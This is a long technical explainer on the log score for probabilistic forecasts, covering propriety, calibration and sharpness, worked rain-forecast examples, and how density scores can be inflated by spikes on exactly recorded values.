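# Log-probability as a score for probabilistic predictions: what it rewards, how it is gamed, and how evaluators defend it

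## The log score and the terms used to judge forecasts

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to each possible outcome, while an ordinary forecast names only one outcome. "A 70% chance of rain tomorrow" is a probabilistic forecast, and so is a bell curve over tomorrow's highest temperature. Such forecasts are hard to judge because each one is a whole distribution, but only one outcome occurs. Whether or not it rains tomorrow, that one day can't show whether 70% was right. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into one number, so that better forecasters should get better scores over many forecasts. The logarithmic score, or log score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. A model can win a comparison by earning an enormous log score on an outcome that anyone could have predicted, a weakness most visible with continuous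 quantities.

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952, in *Rational Decisions*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it back at least that far. Weather forecasting already had an alternative, the quadratic score now called the Brier score. Brier arrived at it in 1950 while looking for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

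The log score's largest use today is probably in language models, which compute a probability for every possible next word in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where a good model should favour "blue" or "clear" over "refrigerator". Researchers also use the score for density models, which assign probability densities to data such as images or sensor readings. Meteorologists call it the ignorance score. It also suits the probabilistic forecasts that epidemiologists now issue routinely. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments on public events, derives all its scores from the log score, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

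### From a forecast to a number

Suppose the possible outcomes form a list, such as rain or no rain. Write q for the forecast and y for the outcome that occurred. Then

log score = ln q(y),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A forecaster who gave 70% to rain scores ln 0.7 = −0.357 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.204 if it stays dry. Higher is better. Certainty in the right outcome earns 0, the maximum, and every halving of the probability costs another 0.693. A forecaster who gave the outcome no chance at all scores minus infinity.

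The logarithm lets scores add up. To find the probability that a forecaster gave to a whole run of independent events, one multiplies the separate probabilities. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that taking the logarithm of this product leaves the ranking of forecasters unchanged, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. (Language models do not even need the independence, since each word's probability already takes account of the words before it.)

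The score is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, shows that the score therefore ignores how close a forecast was to the outcome. If the third of three ordered categories occurs, a forecaster who put all the probability on the second category gets the same log score as one who put it all on the first, although the second category is closer to the third. The score is still strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes.

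For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the probability of any exact value is zero. The forecaster therefore states a probability density, which is probability per unit of the quantity, and the log score is the logarithm of the density at the outcome. For example, if the forecast is a bell curve centred on 15°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the outcome is 16°C, the density at the outcome is 0.176 per degree and the log score is ln 0.176 = −1.737. This density corresponds to a probability of about 0.0176 for the tenth of a degree around 16°C.

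A density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over a tenth of a degree states a density of 10, and if the temperature falls in that range she scores ln 10 = +2.303. Log scores for densities can therefore be positive, and they have no upper limit. They also depend on the unit of measurement. Restating the bell curve in Fahrenheit divides the density by 1.8 and lowers the score by 0.588. Every forecaster's score falls by the same amount, so the differences between scores do not change, but a score on its own means little without the unit.

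### One quantity under several names

This literature is hard to read largely because of its vocabulary. Suppose a language model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 to the three words that actually come next in a text. The product is 0.001, so the average log score is (ln 0.001)/3, or −2.303. The same result goes by the following names.

| Name | How to obtain it | Value | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
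| Average log score | average of ln q(y) | −2.303 nats | higher |
| Average negative log-likelihood, log loss | reverse the sign | 2.303 nats | lower |
| Cross-entropy | the same average, read as an estimate of an expected value | 2.303 nats | lower |
| Ignorance score | divide by 0.693 | 3.322 bits | lower |
| Perplexity | raise e to the power 2.303 | 10 | lower |

Log scores are measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2. One bit is about 0.693 nats. In classification, where a model sorts cases into categories, the negative log score is usually called "log loss". Cross-entropy, written H(p,q), is strictly the expected negative log score of the forecast q if outcomes follow the distribution p. Nobody knows p for English prose, so researchers estimate the cross-entropy by averaging the negative log score over a sample of text.

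Perplexity undoes the logarithm. A perplexity of 10 means that the model did as well, on average, as a guesser who spreads his probability evenly over ten words. This average is geometric. If the probabilities given to three words multiply to 0.001, their geometric mean is the cube root of 0.001, or 0.1, and the perplexity is 1 divided by 0.1. Differences between forecasters' mean scores can be converted the same way. *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020) gives the example of a mean ignorance 3 bits lower than a rival's, which corresponds to placing 2³, or 8, times as much density on the outcomes, as a geometric average.

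The sign of the log score varies by convention. Gneiting and Raftery treat the score as a reward, as does Metaculus. Waghmare and Ziegel say that most recent papers treat it as a penalty, and that "loss function" would then be a better name, but that they cannot change the custom. For discrete outcomes, readers can tell which convention is in use from the sign of the score, since ln q(y) is never above zero, but they can't do this for densities, which can exceed 1.

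### Entropy and KL divergence

Some outcomes are harder to predict than others. Entropy measures this difficulty as the expected negative log probability of an outcome under its own distribution. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats (one bit). A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so a forecaster who knows about the bend can expect a log score of at best −0.325 per toss. The entropy of a density is called differential entropy, and it can be negative. For example, a uniform density over a tenth of a degree has a differential entropy of ln 0.1, or −2.303 nats.

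The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures what a forecaster loses by being wrong about the distribution. It is the expected log score lost by forecasting q when the truth is p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)],

with an integral in place of the sum for densities. Someone who calls the bent coin fair scores −0.693 on every toss, when −0.325 was available on average, so the divergence is 0.368 nats. The cross-entropy is the sum of the two parts, H(p,q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q), or 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368. Only the second part is the forecaster's fault.

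The expected loss depends on which distribution is true and which is the forecast. A forecaster who gives 90% heads for a fair coin loses an average of 0.511 nats per toss compared with forecasting the true probability. If she gives 50% for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, she loses 0.368 nats, so overconfidence is the worse mistake in this pair of cases.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster can score low by stating the wrong odds or by knowing too little about the case. Forecasters use two terms to distinguish these causes. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, calls a method calibrated "if events that are declared to have probability p occur with relative frequency p". When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. For a continuous quantity, her 80% intervals should contain the outcome about 80%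 of the time.

Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. A temperature forecast of "between 14 and 16 degrees" is sharper than "between 5 and 25", even if the temperature reaches 30. Unlike calibration, sharpness can be measured without knowing the outcomes.

A calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round the computer drew a random number μ, representing the current state of the atmosphere, and then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ with variance 1. An ideal forecaster saw μ and stated exactly that curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always stated the long-run distribution of outcomes, a wider bell curve centred on 0 with variance 2. Both passed a standard calibration check, which measures how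 often outcomes fall below each percentile of the forecast. Two other forecasters passed it even though their individual forecasts had errors built in, so the check is rather weak. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that a forecaster should aim for the greatest sharpness that calibration allows.

### Fresh data, the same cases, and averages

Evaluators compute the score on held-out data, meaning cases that were not used to fit the model. This precaution is necessary because models are so often fitted by maximising the log score itself. Maximum likelihood, the most common way to fit a statistical model, chooses the settings that give the training data the highest log score. A model that has memorised its training data therefore scores very well on them. For example, a language model that divided all its probability among its training sentences would give any new sentence a probability of zero.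 *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* accordingly describes perplexity on a separate test set as the standard measure of a language model.

Evaluators average the score over many forecasts because one outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is. If a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance but reports 99%, she will usually get a better score on that forecast, since the event usually happens. Over many forecasts, though, exaggerating like this worsens her average score.

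Forecasters' scores are also comparable only if they forecast the same cases. In a desert where it rains at random on one day in a hundred, a forecaster can say "1%" every day and average about −0.056. If rain is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, even a highly skilled forecaster cannot expect to average better than −0.693. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores from different sets of situations confuses a forecaster's skill with the predictability of what she forecasts.

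### Three forecasters over ten days

Anna, Ben and Carla each state a chance of rain on the same ten days. It rains on five of them. Anna knows only the long-run frequency, so she says 50% every morning. Ben always says either 80% or 20%, and Carla says either 99.9% or 0.1%.

| Day | Weather | Anna | Score | Ben | Score | Carla | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 50% | −0.693 | 80% | −0.223 | 99.9% | −0.001 |
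| 2 | dry | 50% | −0.693 | 20% | −0.223 | 0.1% | −0.001 |
| 3 | rain | 50% | −0.693 | 80% | −0.223 | 99.9% | −0.001 |
| 4 | dry | 50% | −0.693 | 20% | −0.223 | 0.1% | −0.001 |
| 5 | dry | 50% | −0.693 | 80% | −1.609 | 99.9% | −6.908 |
| 6 | rain | 50% | −0.693 | 80% | −0.223 | 99.9% | −0.001 |
| 7 | rain | 50% | −0.693 | 20% | −1.609 | 99.9% | −0.001 |
| 8 | dry | 50% | −0.693 | 20% | −0.223 | 0.1% | −0.001 |
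| 9 | dry | 50% | −0.693 | 20% | −0.223 | 0.1% | −0.001 |
| 10 | rain | 50% | −0.693 | 80% | −0.223 | 99.9% | −0.001 |
| Total (before rounding) | | | −6.931 | | −5.004 | | −6.917 |
| Average | | | −0.693 | | −0.500 | | −0.692 |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated on this record. It rained on half of Anna's 50% days, on four of Ben's five 80% days and on one of his five 20% days. Ben scores higher because his forecasts are sharper. The gap of 1.927 nats means he gave the ten-day sequence about 6.9 times the probability Anna did.

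Carla favoured the correct outcome on nine days, against Ben's eight, but scored almost the same as Anna, who knew nothing about any particular day. All but 0.009 of Carla's loss comes from day 5. Metaculus warns its users about this trade-off: moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. If Carla had said 99% and 1%, she would have totalled −4.696 and beaten Ben, so on such a short record the ranking depends on one dry day and on the difference between 99% and 99.9%. If she had said 90% and 10%, in line with how often she was right, her total would have been −3.251.

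## Why the log score rewards calibrated, sharp forecasts

A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance should expect a worse log score if she reports 90%, or any number other than 70%. The proof takes only a few lines.

### Why honest reports do best

Write p for the forecaster's beliefs and q for her report. By her own lights, her expected score is Σ p(y) ln q(y), which is the cross-entropy with its sign reversed. It therefore has two parts:

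expected score = −H(p) − KL(p‖q).

The forecaster's report q affects only the KL divergence, not the entropy H(p). Reporting her true belief p therefore gives her the best expected score if the divergence is zero when q equals p and positive for every other report.

To show this, we need one fact about logarithms: ln x is never greater than x − 1, and the two are equal only when x = 1. Put x = q(y)/p(y) for each outcome that the forecaster thinks possible. Then

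−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ p(y) [q(y)/p(y) − 1] = Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) ≤ 0.

The last step holds because her beliefs sum to 1 and her reported probabilities for the same outcomes sum to at most 1. The divergence is zero only if q(y) = p(y) for every outcome, so any other report lowers her expected score. The same argument works for densities, with integrals in place of sums.

For the forecaster who believes 70%, the numbers are as follows.

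| Report | Score if it rains | Score if dry | Expected score | Loss from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0.082 |
| 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 | 0.154 |
| 100% | 0 | minus infinity | minus infinity | infinite |

A simpler score, equal to the probability given to the outcome that occurred, can reward dishonest forecasts. Under this score, a forecaster who gave the right outcome 70% would score 0.7. In an example from Metaculus, a forecaster must say how likely a fair die is to land on six. An honest 17% would score 0.72 on average, but 5% would score 0.80, so she would do better by lying. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the 5% forecast. The simpler score has the same problem with densities. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) points out that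 it favours a very narrow forecast placed where the true density is highest.

As Du also notes, the proof works even if rain has no "true" probability, because p can stand for beliefs alone. If outcomes do follow some distribution, the same algebra shows that forecasting that distribution gives the best expected score.

A badly designed contest can reward misreporting even if its scoring formula is proper. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the time a question is open, and some questions can resolve early in only one direction. "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. If the average stopped at resolution, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and lowering her forecast later, because the early forecast would dominate the average if a landing came soon but count for little if none came. Metaculus removes this incentive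 by always averaging up to the scheduled closing date, with scores of zero after an early resolution. Prizes can also distort incentives. Metaculus divides tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each contestant's total score, a method it calls "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

### Separating calibration from information

The same identity explains why one forecaster's record is better than another's. We can group the days on a forecaster's record by the probability of rain she gave. If it rained with frequency r on the days she said q, her average score for that group is −H(r) − KL(r‖q). The divergence is how much higher her average score would have been if she had said r on those days.

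The entropy H(r) depends on how well her groups separate wet days from dry ones. If r̄ is the frequency of rain over the whole record, then averaging over all the days gives

average score = −H(r̄) + average KL(r‖r̄) − average KL(r‖q).

Waghmare and Ziegel describe this kind of split for proper scores in general, with three terms called uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration. Uncertainty is how hard the task is for someone who knows only the long-run frequency of rain. Discrimination rewards sorting the days into groups with different frequencies of rain, and miscalibration penalizes assigning the wrong probabilities to those groups.

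Two calibrated forecasters predict rain in a place where it rains on half the days. One always says 50% and has an average log score of −0.693. The other says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and averages −0.325. Because both are calibrated, the gap of 0.368 comes entirely from the second forecaster's better discrimination between rainy and dry days.

The records of Anna, Ben and Carla, the three rain forecasters compared earlier over ten days, split like this:

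| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −0.693 | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Ben | −0.693 | +0.193 | 0 | −0.500 |
| Carla | −0.693 | +0.423 | −0.421 | −0.692 |

Carla's forecasts separated wet days from dry ones better than Ben's did. It rained on five of the six days when she said 99.9% and on none of the four when she said 0.1%. The penalty for her overconfidence cancelled almost all of the score she gained from this skill. Ten days are far too few for her figures to be reliable, because the frequencies in small groups are partly luck, which inflates both discrimination and miscalibration.

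For a calibrated forecaster, r equals q in every group, so her average score is minus the average entropy of her forecasts. Entropy is lower when a forecast is more concentrated. Among calibrated forecasters who face the same cases, the log score therefore ranks the sharper ones higher, if sharpness is measured by entropy. If a forecaster is sharp but not calibrated, the miscalibration term lowers her score.

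### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues set forecasters the aim of being as sharp as calibration allows, and ranking calibrated forecasters by sharpness fits that aim. In their simulation, four forecasters all passed the calibration check, but the log score separated them. Two were the ideal and climatological forecasters. The third, called "unfocused", blended the correct bell curve with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. The fourth, named after Hamill, who devised the example, gave each forecast to one of three students at random, each biased in a different way.

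| Forecaster | Average width of 90% intervals | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | −1.41 |
| Hamill's | 3.62 | −1.52 |
| Unfocused | 3.68 | −1.53 |
| Climatological | 4.65 | −1.75 |

The forecasters rank in the same order in both columns. Doubling the variance of a bell curve raises its entropy by ½ ln 2, or 0.347 nats, which is the expected gap between the ideal and climatological forecasters. The simulated gap was 0.34.

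Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecast is the ideal one, but noted that this depends on how strictly one defines calibration. The conjecture is false under the definition behind the standard check. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 in odd rounds and 0.25 in even rounds, their construction yields a forecaster whose forecasts are too narrow in the odd rounds and too wide in the even ones, with errors that cancel when the check pools all the rounds. She passes, and her forecasts have 26% less variance on average than the outcomes do. Someone who picked the sharpest forecaster to pass the check would therefore choose her over the ideal one. The log score avoids this mistake because it is strictly proper, so the ideal forecast has the higher expected score in every round.

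In practice the aim is still a useful guide. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed for a wind energy centre on the border between Oregon and Washington. The methods' 90% intervals contained between 88% and 90% of the outcomes, so coverage hardly separated them, but the intervals' average widths were 7.51, 6.55 and 5.31 metres per second. The method with the narrowest intervals also ranked first on the proper score the researchers used.

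### The only smooth local score

Many scores are strictly proper. The quadratic score, for instance, starts with the probability assigned to the actual outcome, which is not a proper score on its own, and makes it strictly proper by subtracting a term that depends on the whole forecast. With three or more possible outcomes, though, the log score is essentially the only smooth, strictly proper score that is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability assigned to the actual outcome.

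The reason is easy to see. Suppose a forecaster earns s(x) when she gave probability x to the outcome, for some smooth function s. She reports her true beliefs, then considers moving a tiny probability ε from outcome i to outcome j. This changes her expected score by about

ε [p(j) s′(p(j)) − p(i) s′(p(i))],

where s′ is the slope of s. If the bracket were positive she would gain by the move, and if it were negative she would gain by the opposite move. Honesty is best only if the bracket is zero, so x s′(x) must have the same value for any two probabilities that can occur in the same forecast.

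With three or more outcomes, this condition forces x s′(x) to equal the same constant c at every probability x. Any two probabilities x and y can each appear in a forecast with some very small probability z, because a third outcome can take up the remainder. So x s′(x) and y s′(y) both equal z s′(z), and therefore each other. The slope of s is then c/x, which gives s(x) = c ln x + d. The word "essentially" is needed because c and d can vary. Changing c can convert nats to bits, and changing d gives everyone the same fixed bonus, neither of which affects a ranking.

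With only two outcomes, a probability x can appear in a forecast only alongside 1 − x, so the condition is much weaker, and the Brier score satisfies it. Any score for a yes-or-no question is trivially local, because the probability of Yes determines the probability of No.

Bernardo proved the corresponding theorem for densities in 1979, according to Ehm and Gneiting (2012). Their paper, *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, also studies a looser definition of "local" that lets a score use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome as well as its height. This definition allows other proper scores. The best known is the Hyvärinen score, which uses only the slope of the log density and the rate at which that slope changes. This makes it convenient for models whose densities are known only up to a constant factor. But a forecast may have two separate humps, one over the positive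 numbers and one over the negative numbers, with a density of zero between them. Moving weight from one hump to the other multiplies each by a constant, which doesn't change the slope of the log density. As Ehm and Gneiting show by adapting an example of Huber's, the Hyvärinen score then can't distinguish a forecaster who gives 90% to a positive number from one who gives 10%. The log score can, because it uses the height of the density.

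### Code lengths and bets

Log scores have two practical readings, which help to explain what a difference of, say, 0.2 nats is worth.

In data compression, a better log score means a shorter record of what happened. Suppose someone wants to record a long series of outcomes in binary digits and expects four possible outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An efficient code uses shorter codewords for more common outcomes, such as 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 digits are exactly the negative log scores in bits. If the probabilities are right, the record averages 1.75 digits per outcome. If all four outcomes are in fact equally likely, the same code averages 2.25 digits when 2 would have been enough, and the extra 0.25 digits is the KL divergence. When the probabilities are not powers of one half, the ideal lengths are fractions, and codes can approach them only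 over long sequences.

The other interpretation of the log score comes from gambling and goes back to a 1956 paper by J. L. Kelly. A bettor divides all his wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to his probabilities q. The bookmaker sets fair odds from her own probabilities b, so a pound bet on outcome y returns 1/b(y) pounds if y occurs. The bettor's wealth is then multiplied by q(y)/b(y), and the logarithm of this factor is the bettor's log score minus the bookmaker's.

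Suppose Anna sets the odds at 50% every day, so she pays £2 for each £1 bet on the outcome that occurs. Ben starts with £100 and each day puts 80% of his money on the outcome he favours and 20% on the other. His wealth is multiplied by 1.6 each day he is right and by 0.4 each day he is wrong, which leaves him with £687 after ten days. This 6.9-fold gain matches the advantage in probability that his log score showed. Carla also starts with £100. She has £1,594 after four days, £3.19 after the fifth, and £101 after the tenth.

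The logarithm comes from reinvesting. If Ben and Carla had instead staked a fresh £10 every day, divided in the same proportions, Ben would have made £36 and Carla about £80. Carla's one big loss would have cost her a single day's stake instead of nearly everything she had won. With fixed stakes, a bettor's expected profit rises in proportion to the probability he puts on the likelier outcome, so he can expect to make more by exaggerating that probability. Betting according to his true beliefs gives the fastest growth only when today's loss shrinks tomorrow's stake.

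Du uses the gambling story to argue for the log score over other scores. A bookmaker whose forecasts scored better on some non-local rule could still expect to lose money to a gambler with a better log score. But he admits that the story describes one particular situation. Anyone who knows exactly how a forecast will make or lose money can use that profit or loss as the score instead of a general rule.

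### Whether near misses deserve credit

Every strictly proper score ranks the true distribution first, but real forecasters rarely have it. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. In an example from Du, outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster's curve is too wide by some factor, and another's is too narrow by the same factor. The wide forecast does better on the log score (by 0.49 nats if the factor is 2) and on the quadratic score. The narrow one does better on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. The two tie on the spherical score, which divides the density at the outcome by a measure of how concentrated the forecast is overall. Much of the argument about which proper score to use concerns locality.

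The case for locality starts from the idea that a forecast should be judged only by the probability it gave to the outcome. Bernardo argued that in assessing a scientist's conclusions one should count only the probability she gave to a small interval around the true value. Du adds that non-local scores can reward the forecaster who gave the outcome less probability. His main example compares two forecasts with the same two-peaked shape but different centres. Forecast A has peaks on either side of 0 and practically no density at 0, while B has one of its peaks there. If the outcome is 0, A gets the better CRPS, because a given forecast's CRPS is best when the outcome falls at its median, however little density the forecast has there.

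Even with ordinary bell curves rather than two-peaked forecasts, the forecast that gave the outcome less density can get the better spherical score. Du compares two bell curves centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. If the outcome is 1.5, the narrower curve gave it 1.7 times the density, but the wider curve gets the better spherical score.

He also objects that non-local scores depend on how one expresses the outcome. Wind power varies with the cube of wind speed, so a forecast of one is also a forecast of the other. In his example, the CRPS switches from favoring one forecaster to favoring the other at a wind speed of 11.5. When he converts the forecasts to cubed speeds, the switch comes at 1,700, which corresponds to a speed of about 11.9. Between 11.5 and 11.9, the winner depends on whether one scores speed or power. The difference between the two forecasters' log scores is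 the same either way, just as it is when the unit changes.

A near miss is often useful, but the log score can penalise it heavily. Suppose two forecasters both predict 15.0°C, one with a standard deviation of 0.01°C and the other with 1°C, and the temperature turns out to be 15.1°C. Both forecasts were excellent for deciding what to wear, but the first scores −46.3 and the second −0.9. Waghmare and Ziegel consider it a disadvantage that the log score harshly penalises a forecaster for too low a density at the outcome, regardless of how close the forecast was overall. One strength of the CRPS, they write, is that it gives better scores to forecasts with more probability near the outcome.

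Du disputes even that description of the CRPS. He traces it to a 1970 theorem by Staël von Holstein, which relied on a narrow definition of when one forecast is "more distant" from the outcome than another. Staël von Holstein noted that the theorem fails under a different definition, and Du's two-peaked forecasts are an example of this failure. When the recorded outcome is uncertain, for instance because of measurement error, Du would include the error in the forecast and keep the log score.

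Du's examples show that "credit for near misses" is a loose description of what the CRPS does, but not that near misses should count for nothing. They also concern single outcomes, and on average the true distribution gets the best CRPS, just as it gets the best log score. Du proves his objection only for the popular families of non-local scores, although he believes it holds for all non-local scores. His distinction between pure inference and practical decisions, which he takes from Bernardo and Smith's textbook *Bayesian Theory*, is more useful. Someone who wants to know which of two models the data support should compare the probabilities the models gave to the data, which is what the log score does. A shopkeeper deciding how much stock to order loses a little if the demand forecast is slightly off and a lot if it is far off, so a score that accounts for distance suits him better. Du recommends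 only that evaluators always include the log score, whatever else they report.

### The price of confident error

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% increases the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. The change therefore improves the forecaster's expected score only if she believes the event has more than a 99.6% chance, which means expecting to be wrong less than about once in 255 such forecasts. Each further nine lowers the score by another 2.3 if the event doesn't happen and adds about a tenth of the previous gain if it does.

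Milder overconfidence also lowers the expected log score. If the true chance is 70%, reports of 50% and 90% are both wrong by 20 points, but 50% scores −0.693 on average and 90% scores −0.765. Machete (2012) proved in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that when two yes-or-no forecasts err by the same amount on either side of the true probability, the less confident one has the better expected log score. The two forecasts have the same expected Brier score, while the more confident one has the better expected spherical score. A less confident forecast can have a better expected log score even when it is further from the truth. In the same example, a report of 43% averages −0.759, slightly better than 90%, although it is wrong by 27 points and implies that the event is less likely than not. Whether it is desirable to favour caution in this way depends on how people will use the forecast.

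The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the log score is too sensitive to small differences between small probabilities. If one forecaster gives an event one chance in 10,000, another gives it one in a million, and the event happens, their scores differ by 4.6 nats. That is also the difference between a forecaster who was certain of the right answer and one who gave it 1%. If one in 10,000 is correct, the second forecaster loses only about 0.0004 nats per forecast on average, but almost all of that loss comes from the one case in 10,000 when the event occurs. A test set of a few hundred cases will probably contain no such event, and if it does contain one, that event may determine the ranking. Gneiting and colleagues are referring to this kind of sensitivity when they say that the log score "lacks robustness". Propriety concerns expected scores, so even under a proper score a short record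 may be unrepresentative.

If a forecaster gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs, the penalty is infinite, and no number of later successes can make the average finite again. In the betting story, this is the bettor who put nothing on the outcome that occurred and lost everything. Selten complained that the log score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to describe a very improbable event as impossible. Du accepts this description but defends the penalty, pointing out that an insurer who believed a disaster had zero probability would have to insure against it for free. He thinks forecasters should replace their zeros with small probabilities that reflect their uncertainty.

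Forecasters often report 0% because an event never occurred in their sample, even if they don't believe it is impossible. A forecaster who runs 50 simulations and sees no flood in any of them might report 0%, though she has learned only that floods are fairly rare. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each kind to the count, would give her 1 in 52, or about 1.9%. Some organisers, such as Metaculus, limit how extreme a forecast may be.

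## Why a probability density can score without limit

A log score can't exceed 0 for a probability, but it has no upper limit for a density. The area under a density curve must be 1, but its height has no limit, since a curve half as wide can be twice as high.

Suppose a forecaster knows for certain that a thermometer marked in tenths of a degree will read 15.0°C. She reports a bell curve centred on 15 with standard deviation σ. Its height at the centre is 1/(σ√(2π)), so her log score is −½ ln(2πσ²). Dividing σ by ten makes the curve ten times as high at the centre and adds ln 10, or about 2.303 nats, to her score.

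| σ | Density at 15°C | Log score of the density | Probability of 14.95 to 15.05°C | Log score of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.399 | −0.919 | 4.0% | −3.222 |
| 0.1°C | 3.99 | 1.384 | 38.3% | −0.960 |
| 0.01°C | 39.9 | 3.686 | 99.9999% | 0.000 |
| 0.001°C | 399 | 5.989 | 100% | 0.000 |
| 0.000001°C | 398,942 | 12.897 | 100% | 0.000 |

The last three forecasts make the same prediction about the thermometer and get the same score in the probability column, but their scores in the density column differ by more than 9 nats. A density multiplied by a small width approximates a probability well only if the curve is roughly level across that width. For the last row, the product would be 39,894, which can't be a probability. Hoogeboom, Cohen and Tomczak (2020) warn more generally, in *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization*, that a density need not approximate a probability,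 since any single point has a probability of zero under a density.

*Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models* (Mattei and Frellsen, 2018) shows the same contrast for neural networks that turn a few hidden random quantities into a distribution over data. If the data are zeros and ones and the network outputs probabilities, the log score is always negative, whatever the network's design. If the data are continuous and the network outputs bell curves of any width, the score has no upper limit. But if the width σ can't fall below some minimum σ₀, no single value can score more than −½ ln(2πσ₀²).

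This can also happen with forecasts that aren't bell curves. Some models divide the range of outcomes into bins and give each bin a probability, and the density is then the bin's probability divided by its width. *ADACAT* (Li, Jain and Abbeel, 2022) lets the model choose the widths as well, so it can raise the density at an outcome by giving the bin more probability or by making it narrower. The density can keep rising as the bin narrows, even though the bin's probability can't go above 1.

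A forecaster can also create a spike with very little probability. Suppose she puts 1% of her probability in a slab a millionth of a degree wide at 15°C and leaves the other 99% in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C. If the recorded value is exactly 15, the density there is at least 10,000 and she scores 9.2, compared with −0.9 for the bell curve alone. If the recorded value is anything else, the slab lowers her score by 0.01. One hit therefore offsets about a thousand misses. If temperatures were recorded with unlimited precision, though, they would fall in the slab only about four times in ten million, even if her bell curve were exactly right.

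### Why narrow forecasts usually lose

In most forecasting problems the centre of the forecast is somewhat wrong, and then a curve that is too narrow scores badly. If the forecast is centred on m and the outcome is y, the log score is

−½ ln(2πσ²) − (y − m)²/(2σ²).

The first term rises as the curve narrows. The second is a penalty for the miss, and it grows when σ shrinks because the same miss is then more standard deviations wide. Write s for the typical error of the centre, meaning the square root of the average squared miss. The expected score is

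−½ ln(2πσ²) − s²/(2σ²).

The expected score's slope with respect to σ is −1/σ + s²/σ³, which is positive when σ is less than s, zero when σ = s, and negative when σ is greater than s. The best width is therefore the typical error, s. With a typical error of 1°C, the expected scores are as follows.

| Stated σ | First term | Penalty for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 1.384 | −50.000 | −48.616 |
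| 0.5°C | −0.226 | −2.000 | −2.226 |
| 1°C | −0.919 | −0.500 | −1.419 |
| 2°C | −1.612 | −0.125 | −1.737 |
| 10°C | −3.222 | −0.005 | −3.227 |

Stating a tenth of the true error lowers the score by 47.2 nats per forecast, while stating ten times the true error lowers it by only 1.8. On fresh data with real errors, the log score therefore needs no extra protection against spikes, because a model that narrows its forecasts without improving them scores much worse.

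### When the typical error is zero

Putting σ = s into the expected score gives the best that a bell curve can achieve:

best expected score = −½ ln(2πs²) − ½ = −1.419 − ln s.

For a typical error of 1°C, the best score is −1.419. It rises to 0.884 for an error of 0.1°C, 3.186 for 0.01°C and 5.489 for 0.001°C. These gains are fair, because each increase of 2.303 reflects an error ten times smaller. But as the typical error s approaches zero, the best score grows without limit. At s = 0 the penalty disappears and only the term that rewards narrowing is left, so the forecaster can always score higher by choosing a smaller σ. In practice, the computer's number format limits how small σ can be. The smallest positive number in standard double precision is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, and a curve of that width would score about 743.

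A forecaster can therefore exploit the loophole only when the data contain values that a forecast can hit exactly. A sensor that is switched off may report the same number every hour, or a spreadsheet may contain a column calculated from two others. Rounding has the same effect even if nobody can predict which rounded value will come next, since a model can put a spike on each possible value. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives the example of image pixels stored as whole numbers, where a density model can reach arbitrarily high scores even on test data. Some evaluators avoid such data. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a benchmark for models that predict numbers from tables of data, drops datasets whose target takes only a few distinct values.

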